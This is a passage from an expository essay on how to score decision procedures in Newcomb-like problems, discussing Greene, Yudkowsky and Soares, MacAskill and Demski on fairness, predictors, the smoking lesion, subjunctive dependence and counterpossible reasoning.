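Any claim about who ends up rich also needs an assumption about the agent's beliefs. In Nozick's original description, you have "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Greene points out that this confidence could be misplaced, so it implies nothing about actual payouts. He therefore runs each experiment in an idealised version of the case, where the agent's probabilities match the objective chances. The score doesn't need this separate assumption because its probabilities come from the setup.

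### Greene's case for testing decision theories

Greene prefers the experiment on decision theories as a test of rationality. People may fail to get what they want because they lack the ability, have false beliefs or are unlucky, and he finds it odd to add their rationality to this list. So he suggests that if we specify the goals and remove all differences in ability, belief and luck, the decision makers who tend to do best are the most rational.

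He finds a precedent in the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. In standard game theory, they pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads", and they win more than half the time. Schelling thought the best rule available in such a game is rational, however one justifies it.

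Greene rejects the reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. He says the predictor rewards agents whom it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons for one-boxing. He excludes cases in which a demon kills people for using CDT, just as we wouldn't judge a flu treatment by a trial in which someone had poisoned all the patients who received it. He allows only what others call *fair* problems, in which a procedure affects the payoff only through its outputs. In his view, those who think that rationality is about choosing the most effective act should accept that rational agents do worse in some fair problems. Many of them do accept this.

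Another of Greene's arguments concerns agents with limited time or brainpower. An act has the same results however the agent arrived at it, so an experiment on acts can't distinguish a quick rule of thumb from an hour of calculation that leads to the same choice. To study such agents, we have to compare their ways of deciding, and Greene thinks it would be an advantage to study ideal agents in the same way. This argument seems much weaker than the first. A single method for both kinds of agent would be convenient, but that doesn't show which method identifies the rational choice for an ideal agent.

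The argument about hindrances is more persuasive, but it depends on what counts as luck. A two-boxer who finds an empty box could complain that she was in worse circumstances than a one-boxer who found a full one. If we equalise those circumstances too, by giving both agents a full box, we repeat the experiment on acts, and the two-boxer wins by $1,000. Greene would have to answer that the empty box wasn't bad luck, because he requires an experiment to capture all the effects of its independent variable, and the two-boxer's theory made her box likely to be empty.

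## What must be assumed about the procedure's output

In every example so far, inserting a policy into the setup has produced a single payoff for each combination of chance values. This can fail if the procedure has no output for a situation that matters, or if its outputs contradict the setup's description of the predictor. There is then no payoff to average. Five assumptions rule out these failures.

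### An output for every state the setup uses

Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down in the desert. He offers the only other driver a reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He never does anything that will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay once he is home. He is such a bad liar that the driver knows it too and leaves him there. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls this the best intuitive case he has heard for considering an agent's dispositions as well as the effects of her acts.

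In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent will die without the ride, and death counts as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent would pay.

| Policy on reaching the city | Driver correct (0.99) | Driver errs (0.01) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

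The agent makes this choice in the city, but the driver responds to it in the desert. Suppose the driver never errs. An agent who would refuse then never reaches the city, so the information state "in the city, with the driver waiting" has probability zero for her. In the umbrella problem, she could ignore a state with probability zero, such as a forecast that never comes. Here she can't, because the driver leaves her to die in the desert on the basis of her output for that state.

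A procedure can't always save work by skipping situations it will never reach. Whether the hitchhiker reaches the city depends on her output for the city, so the procedure would have to work out that output before it could tell that skipping it was safe. If the procedure returned nothing for the city, the driver would have nothing to forecast, and neither row of the table would apply.

Counterfactual mugging depends on the same assumption. If the coin lands heads, your payoff depends on how you would have answered a request that Omega never makes.

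It is usually clear what the assumption requires of a computer program, because you can run the program on any input, but it is less clear for a person. Someone dying of thirst may not have a settled disposition about whether to pay once she reaches a cash machine. The setup must then specify one, perhaps as a probability that she would pay.

### The same output wherever the procedure runs

Inserting one policy in several places assumes that the procedure gives the same output for the same input in each place. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work, both will give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048.

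A policy has only one output for each information state. Without this assumption, the best plan in Newcomb's problem would be to one-box in the predictor's model and two-box in front of the real boxes, which would earn $1,001,000 every time. No policy can do that, because the two situations share an information state.

If the inputs differ, the outputs may differ too. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending FDT, discusses a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A predictor named Omicron simulates the agent facing the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and puts the million in the box only if the simulated agent takes both boxes. The simulated agent believes that this is Newcomb's problem, while the real agent knows that she is dealing with Omicron. That makes two information states and four policies:

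| Told "this is Newcomb's problem" | Told "this is Newcomb's Revenge" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | Take both | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take one | $0 |

Critics use the case against FDT. Its followers one-box when they think they face Newcomb's problem, so they get only $1,000 from Omicron. The post replies that an agent who knew the whole setup, including what the simulated agent hears, would take both boxes in each state. But she might also face the real Newcomb's problem, in which case the setup should include both problems. If the predictors are perfect, two-boxing on hearing "this is Newcomb's problem" then scores higher than one-boxing when the chance of dealing with Omicron is above roughly one half.

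The assumption also leaves room for slips and changes of mind. Yudkowsky tells of a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a gas station, and who held that this was acceptable as long as he had meant to buy gas when he turned in and had then changed his mind. For Yudkowsky, the agent's decision is what she ends up doing, so resolving to one-box and then taking both boxes counts as two-boxing. If a seizure sometimes makes her act differently from how she decided, he treats it as a chance event after the decision. You can treat a predictor's misreadings as chance events too.

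In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and none wherever ours prints one. The two calculators are running the same algorithm if a minus sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it means "negative". He argues that nothing in the machines themselves determines whether they run the same algorithm.

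This is a serious objection to FDT, which requires an agent to consider every place where something computes her decision function. It is less serious for the score, because the setup specifies what each forecast leads the predictor to do. A mark in the predictor's notebook counts as "one-box" if it leads the predictor to fill the box. But anyone writing a setup for a real predictor must still decide what the predictor's forecasts depend on.

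### Outputs that fit the setup

Suppose a predictor who is never wrong writes "left" or "right" on a board. The agent reads the board and then goes through the left door, which pays $10, or the right door, which pays $20.

| Policy | Predictions that would come true | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | "left" | $10 |
| Always go right | "right" | $20 |
| Do what the board says | "left" or "right" | $10 or $20 |
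| Do the opposite of what the board says | none | undefined |

The contrarian in the bottom row goes right if the board shows "left" and left if it shows "right", so the prediction is false either way. No combination of prediction and act satisfies the setup, so there is no payoff to average and her score is undefined.

An agent who does the opposite of whatever the predictor writes on the board follows a simple procedure, but neither prediction about her would come true. The fault lies with the setup, which assumes both that the predictor is right about everyone and that everyone can read the prediction before acting. If an agent instead obeys the board, either prediction would come true, so her score depends on the one the predictor writes, and the setup doesn't specify which.

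You can repair the setup by specifying which input the prediction is about. For example, the predictor could work out what the agent would do on reading "left" and write the answer on the board. The contrarian would go right on reading "left", so the predictor writes "right". She reads that, goes left and gets $10. The predictor correctly forecast her response to "left", even though she doesn't use the door written on the board. The agent who obeys the board also gets $10, and every policy has exactly one score.

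Authors often build their problems this way. In the transparent Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a secret that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, sends the agent a letter and then publishes the secret unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on getting the letter. If she never errs, an agent who would pay scores −$1,000, and an agent who would refuse gets no letter and scores $0.

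The story, however, begins with the letter already in the agent's hand. An agent who would refuse can't be in that position if the blackmailer is infallible. An error rate makes the position possible. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a fraction *e* of the agents who would refuse. Each of those agents loses $1,000,000, so refusing scores −1,000,000*e*, which is better than −$1,000 as long as *e* is below 0.1%. At Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 0.09%, refusing scores −$900. (They say that the agent should pay if the error rate is 0.011%, but refusing would then score −$110. They probably meant 0.11%.)

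In one case in MacAskill's critique, a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times writes a note announcing the prediction. That error rate is enough to make an agent who always defies that note extremely rare instead of impossible.

Adding an error rate doesn't solve the problem of the contrarian at the board. She makes every prediction she reads false, which contradicts both "right 99% of the time" and "never wrong". The setup has to specify how the errors arise. For example, the predictor might work out her response to "left" and then write down the wrong word 1% of the time. She would get $10 in 99 cases out of 100 and $20 in the other, for a score of $10.10.

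### What a predictor knows about random outputs

If a policy outputs probabilities instead of a definite act, the setup must specify whether the predictor can foresee the result of the agent's random draw or knows only the probabilities.

The standard example comes from an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death says he is coming for the man tomorrow, so the man flees to Aleppo, where Death had been expecting to find him. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein, includes a version in which you can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo for free. Death has already picked the city where he predicted you would be. You die if you and Death are in the same city, and surviving is worth $1,000 to you.

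If Death is a perfect predictor, staying and fleeing both score $0. You might instead toss a coin in your head. If Death can foresee how that coin will land, he will be waiting, and tossing it also scores $0. If he knows only that you are equally likely to be in either city, you will survive half the time wherever he goes, and tossing the coin scores $500.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed added the option of buying a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee that you will buy it but not how it will land. As Greene notes, half of those who buy the coin survive, while nearly everyone else dies. Buying it scores 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499.

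| Policy | Death foresees your mental coin | Death knows only its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $0 |
| Flee | $0 | $0 |
| Toss a coin in your head | $0 | $500 |
| Buy the random coin | $499 | $499 |

So the purchase is worth making only if Death can predict what you'll do even when you try to choose randomly on your own. If the setup doesn't say whether he can, you can't tell which policy is best.

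When the probabilities are unequal, you also need to know how Death uses them to choose a city. Suppose you stay in Damascus with probability 0.9. If Death always goes to the city where you are more likely to be, you survive 10% of the time. If he instead picks Damascus with probability 0.9, independently of your choice, you survive 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

Standard versions of CDT advise against buying the coin, even when Death can foresee everything except how it lands, because they hold Death's location fixed. If you think he is in Damascus with probability *d*, CDT values fleeing at $1,000*d* and staying at $1,000(1 − *d*), and one of these is always at least $500. CDT values the coin at $499, the same as its score, but disagrees with the score about what you would get without the coin.

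Yudkowsky and Soares call it "wildly irrational" to pass up an even chance of survival for a dollar. Greene suggests a reply for CDT. If deliberation ends in a tie between the two cities, your real options are two ways of breaking the tie, one that Death can predict and one that he can't. CDT could then recommend the unpredictable one, because it is less likely to send you to the city where Death is.

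Newcomb's problem has a similar gap. Suppose the predictor knows only the probabilities and fills the opaque box whenever one-boxing is the likelier act. An agent who one-boxes 51% of the time always finds the box full, and she takes the extra $1,000 in 49% of cases. She scores $1,000,490, more than she would get by always one-boxing. A footnote in Nozick's original paper closes this gap. As Yudkowsky reports it, the predictor leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will decide by flipping a coin. Under that rule, she would score $490.

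### Why the problem must be fair

In the score formula, the payoff u(c, policy) depends only on the chance values c and the policy, not on the kind of procedure that produced the policy. Two procedures with the same policy must therefore get the same payoff under the same chance values. A problem that meets this condition is called fair.

Yudkowsky describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the contents of the opaque box depend on people's decision theory rather than their choice. The predictor hates people who follow a theory called Q. At 7 a.m. it finds that Quenya follows Q and leaves her box empty, but it fills the box for everybody else. They all therefore take both boxes, and Quenya gets $1,000 while the others get $1,001,000.

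Here "take both boxes" has two payoffs, so you can't score it as a policy. You could calculate a separate average for each kind of agent, but you couldn't use the difference to judge who chooses better, since everyone made the same choice.

For the same reason, we can't judge how effective CDT is from the demon that Greene excludes, which kills users of CDT. The demon's victims would still die if they kept their theory but always made the best available choice.

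*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* adds an argument from symmetry. For any character who pays a million dollars to users of CDT, you can describe another who pays a million to users of FDT. If you score theories over a weighted mixture of problems and give mirror-image cases equal weight, they cancel out, and only the fair problems affect how the theories compare.

The argument depends on the equal weights. If demons who hated CDT were common and demons who hated its rivals were rare, people would have a good practical reason to avoid CDT, much as people may have reason to hide their religion from a persecutor. But that wouldn't show that CDT makes bad choices.

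### Three definitions of fairness

Yudkowsky calls a problem *decision-determined* if the mechanism that produces the payoffs uses no property of the agent except what sort of choices she makes in the problem. It may still use dice, coins and other outside events.

He uses an example about two vaccines to explain why the condition has to be about the mechanism. Everyone who has taken vaccine A was sick for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were sick for a month. People with a certain gene would be sick for only a day after taking B, but none of them has ever tried it. The outcome therefore depends on the gene as well as the choice of vaccine, even though everyone who has made the same choice so far has had the same outcome.

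Yudkowsky contrasts decision-determined problems with *action-determined* ones, in which the payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. He argues that no procedure does better than CDT on action-determined problems, and a defender of CDT might say that only these are fair. Newcomb's problem isn't one of them, because the predictor responds to a choice the agent hasn't made yet. Yudkowsky grants that it sounds just to hold agents responsible only for what they have done. But he points out that decision-determined problems use no extra information about the agent, since in both classes only her choices and chance determine the payoffs.

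Yudkowsky and Soares later informally defined a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". This excludes problems in which a mind reader pays people for being disposed to two-box in some other problem.

Greene calls a problem *theory-extensional* if the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem meets this definition even though followers of CDT reliably end up poor in it, because they end up poor by two-boxing, and so does anyone else who two-boxes.

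The definitions agree about the demon but differ about other cases:

| Case | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky and Soares | Greene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demon kills users of CDT | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A mind reader pays agents who would two-box elsewhere | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| A vaccine's effect depends on a gene | Excluded | Excluded, read literally | Allowed |
| The predictor leaves the box empty for coin-flippers | Excluded | Unclear | Allowed |

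Greene's definition is the closest to what the score requires. You can treat the gene as a chance variable if it is equally common among users of every procedure you compare. You can also handle the mind reader by including the other problem's information state in the setup, as with Newcomb's Revenge. If a policy can output probabilities, a rule against flipping coins restricts its outputs.

Yudkowsky's definition is also too narrow in requiring that the agent definitely face each choice the mechanism refers to. Taken literally, this excludes the hitchhiker who would refuse to pay an infallible driver, since she never reaches the city. Yet he seems willing to apply his theory to such a driver. The score requires only that she have an output for the state of being in the city.

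He does say that a realistic version of Parfit's problem isn't strictly decision-determined. Some people blush more readily than others, and some sincerely believe that they will pay but won't. A driver who reads faces will respond to these differences as well as to what the passenger would do. If blushing depends on how a passenger reasons, the driver can treat two passengers with the same policy differently, so the problem isn't entirely fair.

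### The dispute over fairness

The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to which option people choose, regardless of their reasons. A procedure that always picks the first option in alphabetical order will choose "one-box" over "two-box" and get the million, although it doesn't consider usefulness. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* overlooks this when arguing that the problem is unfair. The commenter claims that the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option and, because "useful" is a causal notion, in effect punishes them for following CDT.

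A harder case comes from a footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares. Fiona is an FDT agent. Someone keeps a copy of her and punishes anybody who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, because the copy chooses whatever she chooses. Carl, a CDT agent, may well win. The game seems unfair to Fiona, even though nobody in it inspects anyone's decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare her results with those Carl gets in a game against a copy of himself, but they don't know how to construct such counterparts in general. They give this as one reason their notion of fairness is still informal.

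MacAskill objected to this informality. He thought that doing best on fair problems was a weak argument for FDT if nobody could define that class of problems or say why it is interesting. Demski agreed that the paper should have defined "fair" exactly in at least one setting, and suggested the one-player game tree.

A game tree starts at a single point and branches at every chance event and every choice. Points in the same information state get the same output, and each path through the tree ends in a payoff. To represent Newcomb's problem, you can treat the prediction as an earlier point in the same information state as the real choice. The agent's output at that earlier point determines whether the box is full, and a chance event can then reverse that result 1% of the time.

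Two procedures with the same policy follow the same paths through such a tree with the same probabilities, so they get the same score. The tree can't include a demon that kills users of CDT, because the tree branches only on chance events and choices, and an agent's decision theory is neither. Demski says the setting "isn't rich enough" to represent an unfair problem, though he thinks it covers a wide range of fair ones.

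The tree also clarifies Fiona's case. What the copy does is a fixed fact for Carl, but for Fiona it is another point at which her own output applies. They therefore face different trees, so their winnings are not directly comparable.

This answers the first half of MacAskill's complaint by defining the class, although the definition doesn't specify when we may put a real predictor into the tree as another point where the agent chooses. The definition also doesn't explain why the class is interesting, which is the second half of the complaint. Yudkowsky's version of the hitchhiker story seems to me a better place to look for that explanation.

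The driver in that case spends $20 on food and gas and hopes to get $100 back. He has no opinion about rationality and would treat a box that reliably produced $100 the same way. Employers, lenders and customers also act on forecasts of what other people will do, and these forecasts are usually better than chance. Problems in which payoffs depend on predicted choices are therefore common, even if the predictors are rarely infallible.

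### A checklist

Before calculating a score, it is worth asking:

- What input does the procedure get at each place where the setup uses its output, and does it return something for that input even if the agent will never receive it?
- Do places with the same input get the same output, with any slips or misreadings entered as chance variables?
- Does every policy lead to exactly one payoff for each combination of chance values? (Try the policy of doing the opposite of any prediction the agent can see.)
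- If the agent randomises, does the predictor foresee the result or know only the probabilities, and how does it act on them?
- Would two different procedures with the same policy get the same payoffs?

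## Deciding which facts change with the output

When you replace one policy with another, the chance variables keep their probabilities, but other facts, such as a predictor's forecast, may change with the output. You can't calculate either policy's score until you decide which facts depend on the output.

In most of the problems so far, it was easy to tell which facts change with the output. The weather, for example, doesn't depend on who carries an umbrella. But two people can read the same problem, disagree about which facts change, and get different scores even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

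### The smoking lesion

The usual example is a medical case that Greene takes from the philosopher Andy Egan. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because some people have a condition (traditionally a lesion) that tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than abstainers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she will get cancer.

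Egan gives no numbers. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that they all get cancer and nobody else does. Cancer costs 100 units of utility and smoking is worth 1. In a town of 1,000 people, the lesion might be spread like this:

| | With the lesion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 smokers | 120 | 80 |
| 800 abstainers | 80 | 720 |

Among smokers, 60% have the lesion, compared with 10% of abstainers. If you treat the lesion as a chance variable, its probability is 0.2 under either policy. If you instead infer its probability from people's behaviour, it is 0.6 for smoking and 0.1 for abstaining.

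| Policy | Lesion as a chance variable | Lesion rate read off behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −19 | −59 |
| Abstain | −20 | −10 |

Both columns describe the town correctly. Its smokers average −59 and its abstainers −10. But 200 people would have the lesion whether everyone in town smoked or no one did, and the average would be −19 if everyone smoked and −20 if no one did. The right-hand column compares two groups of people whose health differed before any of them decided whether to smoke.

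Greene uses the left-hand column. Susan thinks neither her decision nor her decision theory affects the lesion, and in Greene's idealised version of the case she is right. An independent process gives the lesion to some percentage of the population, whatever theory they follow. Abstaining therefore deprives Susan of the pleasure of smoking without preventing any cancer. Greene says this would be a classic Newcomb problem if her decision theory did affect the lesion. The right-hand column could then be correct.

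The lesion is supposed to influence what people do, which is a little awkward. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that an agent with a built-in disposition to smoke isn't running FDT but some other procedure. The setup has to specify how the lesion works. If the lesion sometimes overrides a person's decision, you can model the override as a slip. If it changes which procedure people have, then having a particular procedure is evidence about the lesion but still doesn't cause it.

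### A predictor who goes by nationality

MacAskill points out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem needn't study how the agent thinks, though people usually imagine one who does. Perhaps Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor only checks whether the agent is Scottish or English.

Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and leaves it empty for everyone English, and a fraction *q* of the players are Scots. A player's nationality doesn't depend on her policy, so one-boxing scores $1,000,000*q* and two-boxing scores $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for any value of *q*.

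Comparing the players' average winnings would give a very different answer. Suppose half the players are Scots, 90% of the Scots one-box, and 90% of the English two-box. The predictor is then right 90% of the time. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, the same as the scores for an ordinary Newcomb predictor with 90% accuracy. Yet a Scot who switches from two-boxing to one-boxing loses $1,000, because the box was full either way.

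MacAskill uses this case to argue against FDT. The predictor isn't running the agent's algorithm or anything like it, so FDT would presumably treat the forecast as only a correlation and recommend two-boxing. He thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT two-boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate it.

Vaniver, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, accepts the verdict but doesn't consider it a problem. The predictor uses either features you can control, such as whether you decide to one-box, or features you can't, such as being Scottish. If it uses features you can't control, you may as well take the extra $1,000.

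Demski is more sympathetic to MacAskill. He agrees that FDT seems to two-box more often than its supporters would like, though he doubts that one-boxing is right against a predictor this crude. He also suggests that the forecast might partly depend on the output. For example, a Scot might two-box because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If that Scot were to one-box, perhaps the other readers would too, and the statistics about Scots would change. Demski thinks the change may be too small to affect the forecast.

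Whether a change in the share of one-boxers is too small to matter depends on how the predictor uses the statistics. Suppose the predictor fills the box for all Scots if most of them one-box. Raising the share of one-boxers from 70% to 80% then has no effect, but raising it from 45% to 55% fills the box. If the predictor instead fills each Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, a ten-point increase is worth $100,000 to you, a hundred times what you give up by one-boxing.

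Vaniver's answer seems right for the case as MacAskill tells it. But MacAskill also mentions a predictor who knows how you have acted in the past, and that case is less clear. If you faced the same problem last year, in the same information state and with the same procedure, then your policy determined that choice too, so a forecast based on that choice changes with the output.

### Dependence by degrees

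MacAskill has a related objection about borderline cases. In one case, a physical condition makes people likely to one-box and also, by some blind process, causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. He expects FDT to recommend two-boxing, just as it would recommend smoking in the lesion case. But if another agent inspects people for the condition and puts the money in by hand, he thinks FDT must recommend one-boxing, because somebody is making a prediction. He finds it implausible that this difference should matter so much, or that there should be a precise point at which a process becomes sophisticated enough to count as a predictor.

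Vaniver replies that the inspector makes no difference. The condition comes before the decision in both versions, and an FDT agent would treat it as depending on her decision only if she thought it did. Vaniver also sees nothing strange in a small change altering the best choice. If you prefer the cheaper of two hotels and it slowly raises its price, you will switch at some point.

If dependence comes in degrees, the scores do not jump suddenly. Suppose the forecast matches the output with probability *k* and otherwise ignores it. One-boxing then scores 1,000,000*k* − 1,000 more than two-boxing. This difference changes smoothly as *k* rises, and the best policy switches at *k* = 0.001, where the two policies tie. But if a process must either count as running the agent's algorithm or not, as some statements of FDT suggest, the scores would jump, and MacAskill's objection would still apply.

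### Going by causal influence

Greene counts only what an agent causes by adopting a theory. By this test, a forecast based on the agent's present way of thinking changes with the output, but a forecast made before the agent was born doesn't, because no theory the agent adopts could have affected it. Greene says that an experiment on the second kind of case would measure the effects of whatever produced the agent (an "agent generator"), and that we would learn nothing from it about the agent's rationality.

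The time at which an agent adopts a procedure can therefore matter a great deal. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a wealthy computer program and a blackmailer who has obtained a copy of its original code. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he concludes from the code that the program would pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the program can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

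The program can't causally affect the code the blackmailer already has by rewriting itself. If you hold his forecast fixed, the change never helps, and it costs the program an extra $50 million if he releases the virus. So by a causal test applied at that moment, the program should leave its code unchanged. A procedure in its original code that refuses to pay would have influenced the forecast and prevented the virus's release.

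Soares and Fallenstein think the program should rewrite itself. The blackmailer is reasoning about code that faces the same choice and will reach the same conclusion. If his forecast depends on that conclusion, refusing scores $0 and paying scores −$100 million.

### Going by correlation

You could instead count a fact as changing with the output whenever the two are correlated. This gives the right-hand column in the smoking case, which is a reason to doubt this rule. A less obvious problem is that a correlation can appear or disappear depending on which agents you consider.

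Soares and Fallenstein give another example of this. A program that invests in shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company whose shares it holds, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the program perfectly learns whether the scandal will happen. If there will be no scandal and the program would pay him $100 million when asked, or if there will be a scandal and it would refuse, he sends it a message that explains all this and asks for the money.

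| Policy on getting the message | No scandal (0.996) | Scandal (0.004) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 million | −$150 million | −$100.2 million |
| Refuse | $0 | −$150 million | −$0.6 million |

The program's output affects whether the message is sent, but not whether there is a scandal. Among programs that have received the message, though, every one that refuses has a scandal and none that pays does. An EDT agent that has received the message therefore pays $100 million to avoid the bad news. Among all programs, including those that get no message, refusing and having a scandal are uncorrelated.

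The nationality case has the same defect. A commenter on MacAskill's post notes that EDT might two-box there, because an Englishwoman who knows her own nationality has no chance of finding the million, whichever boxes she takes. One-boxing correlates with a full box only in the combined population of Scots and English.

### Going by the function

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that FDT uses *subjunctive dependence*, which requires more than statistical correlation. If someone copies down a calculator's answer, what she writes depends on the output, because a different output would have led her to write something else. This is ordinary causal dependence, which they treat as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Subjunctive dependence also links their two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, although neither affects the other.

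When an FDT agent imagines a different output, she changes everything that subjunctively depends on it and holds the rest fixed. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that the forecast in Newcomb's problem changes with the output because the predictor analyses how the agent makes decisions.

Greene and Levinstein, in *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, use the term *algorithmic dependence* for dependence between the outputs of agents' decision procedures. They show that EDT, CDT and FDT can share one formula for the expected utility of an act *a*:

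EU(a) = Σ_s P_a(s) × u(a, s)

Here *s* is a state of the world, and the theories differ only in what P_a(s) means. For EDT, it is the probability of *s* given that you do *a*. For CDT, it is the probability that *s* would hold if you did *a*. For FDT, it is the probability that *s* would hold if your algorithm returned *a* for this input.

They apply this to Aomame and her psychological twin, who are in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing. As with Dorothea and Theodora, defecting is always better for Aomame if the twin's choice is held fixed. If the twin's choice follows Aomame's, cooperating gives her $5 and defecting gives her $1.

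The dependence can also be partial. Greene and Levinstein pair Aomame with Randolf, who chooses at random between following CDT and FDT. He follows FDT with probability *r*, in which case he does whatever Aomame does, and otherwise he defects. Cooperating gives her an expected utility of 5*r* and defecting gives her 1, so she should cooperate if *r* is above 0.2.

The three tests sort the facts in these examples as follows:

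| Does this fact follow the output? | Causal influence of adopting the procedure | Correlation | Same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Susan has the lesion | No | Yes | No |
| A forecast based on the agent's present procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A forecast from running her procedure before she was born | No | Yes | Yes |
| A forecast based on nationality | No | Yes, unless she knows her nationality | No |
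| The choice of a twin in another room | No | Yes | Yes |

The score doesn't favor any of these tests over the others. You have to choose one, or at least decide each case, before you can calculate the score.

### How similar two procedures must be

Real people rarely share exactly the same procedure, so a test based on the function has to allow for similar ones. Greene and Levinstein add a parameter, *sim*, that determines how closely one procedure's output follows another's. At one extreme, only the outputs of exact copies of the agent's procedure change with its output, and at the other, the outputs of all decision procedures do.

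They use *sim* to interpret the question "What if everyone did that?" Jimmy wants a can of cola from a company whose mining operation makes people ill. The company will stop mining only if a great many people boycott the drink. If *sim* links Jimmy's decision to those of many other customers, refraining could end the mining. If it links his decision to only a few, refraining achieves nothing, so he may as well buy the cola.

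Greene and Levinstein consider it a virtue that a moral philosopher can set *sim* to match her convictions about such cases. This is much less of a virtue if you want the score to settle a dispute, because someone who adjusts *sim* until two-boxers lose can't then cite their losses as evidence against two-boxing.

An account can also treat too many facts as changing with the agent's output. MacAskill suggests that if some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, an agent following FDT would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. Demski agrees that a good account must rule this out.

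### Supposing an output that the procedure doesn't give

A difficulty remains even after you decide which facts change with the output. A deterministic procedure gives only one output in each information state, so to ask what would happen if it gave another, you must suppose something false. If the procedure is a computer program, the supposition may even be mathematically impossible, like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336.

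Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a *counterpossible*. Some seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give an example from computer science. Most experts think that P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, is smaller than NP, the class whose solutions they can check quickly. If the two were the same, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. That conditional would still seem true after someone had proved that P and NP differ. But in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one could just as easily deduce that encryption would become safer.

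MacAskill doubts that such suppositions can provide the answers FDT requires. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so when he tries to imagine a world where the sum comes out differently, he gets one with radically different laws, no atoms and nothing of value. Imagining such a world doesn't help an agent decide how many boxes to take.

This is less of a problem for the score when the setup already marks every place that uses the output. You can then insert a different policy as you would put a new value into a formula, and neither of the two versions you compare contains a contradiction. Demski makes a similar point about game trees, where one can say which policy is best without any theory of counterpossibles. The problem returns if you have only a complete description of a world that includes the agent, with none of those places marked.

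### Attempts to do without the marks

One idea Soares and Fallenstein consider is to evaluate an act *a* using the probabilities of outcomes given that the agent does *a*. If the agent is certain not to do *a*, then doing *a* has probability zero and these conditional probabilities are undefined. Adding a little uncertainty doesn't fix the problem. Suppose an agent would take the best act only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Given that it takes that act, it is probably damaged and would pay to have itself reset, so the best act looks bad.

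Another idea is to draw a diagram in which the agent's algorithm has its own node, with arrows to everything that depends on it. You change the node and follow the arrows to see what else changes. Suppose an opponent copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The diagram has arrows from the agent's algorithm and from a random variable to the opponent's choice. Cooperating scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

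That works once you have the diagram, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to draw it. You would need to recognise the agent's algorithm even if someone had disguised it or rewritten it in another programming language. You would also need to work out how changing one algorithm affects others that resemble it or model it imperfectly.

Their other attempt replaces the diagram with a search for proofs. Both the agent and the world are programs. The search goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a policy and a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the world produces that outcome if the agent follows that policy. It returns the first such policy it finds. In the blackmail case with the stolen code, the best outcome is that no virus appears. There is no proof that paying leads to this outcome, but there is a proof that refusing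 does, since the blackmailer's copy of the code would refuse as well. So the search returns "refuse", without anyone having to mark where the agent's algorithm occurs.

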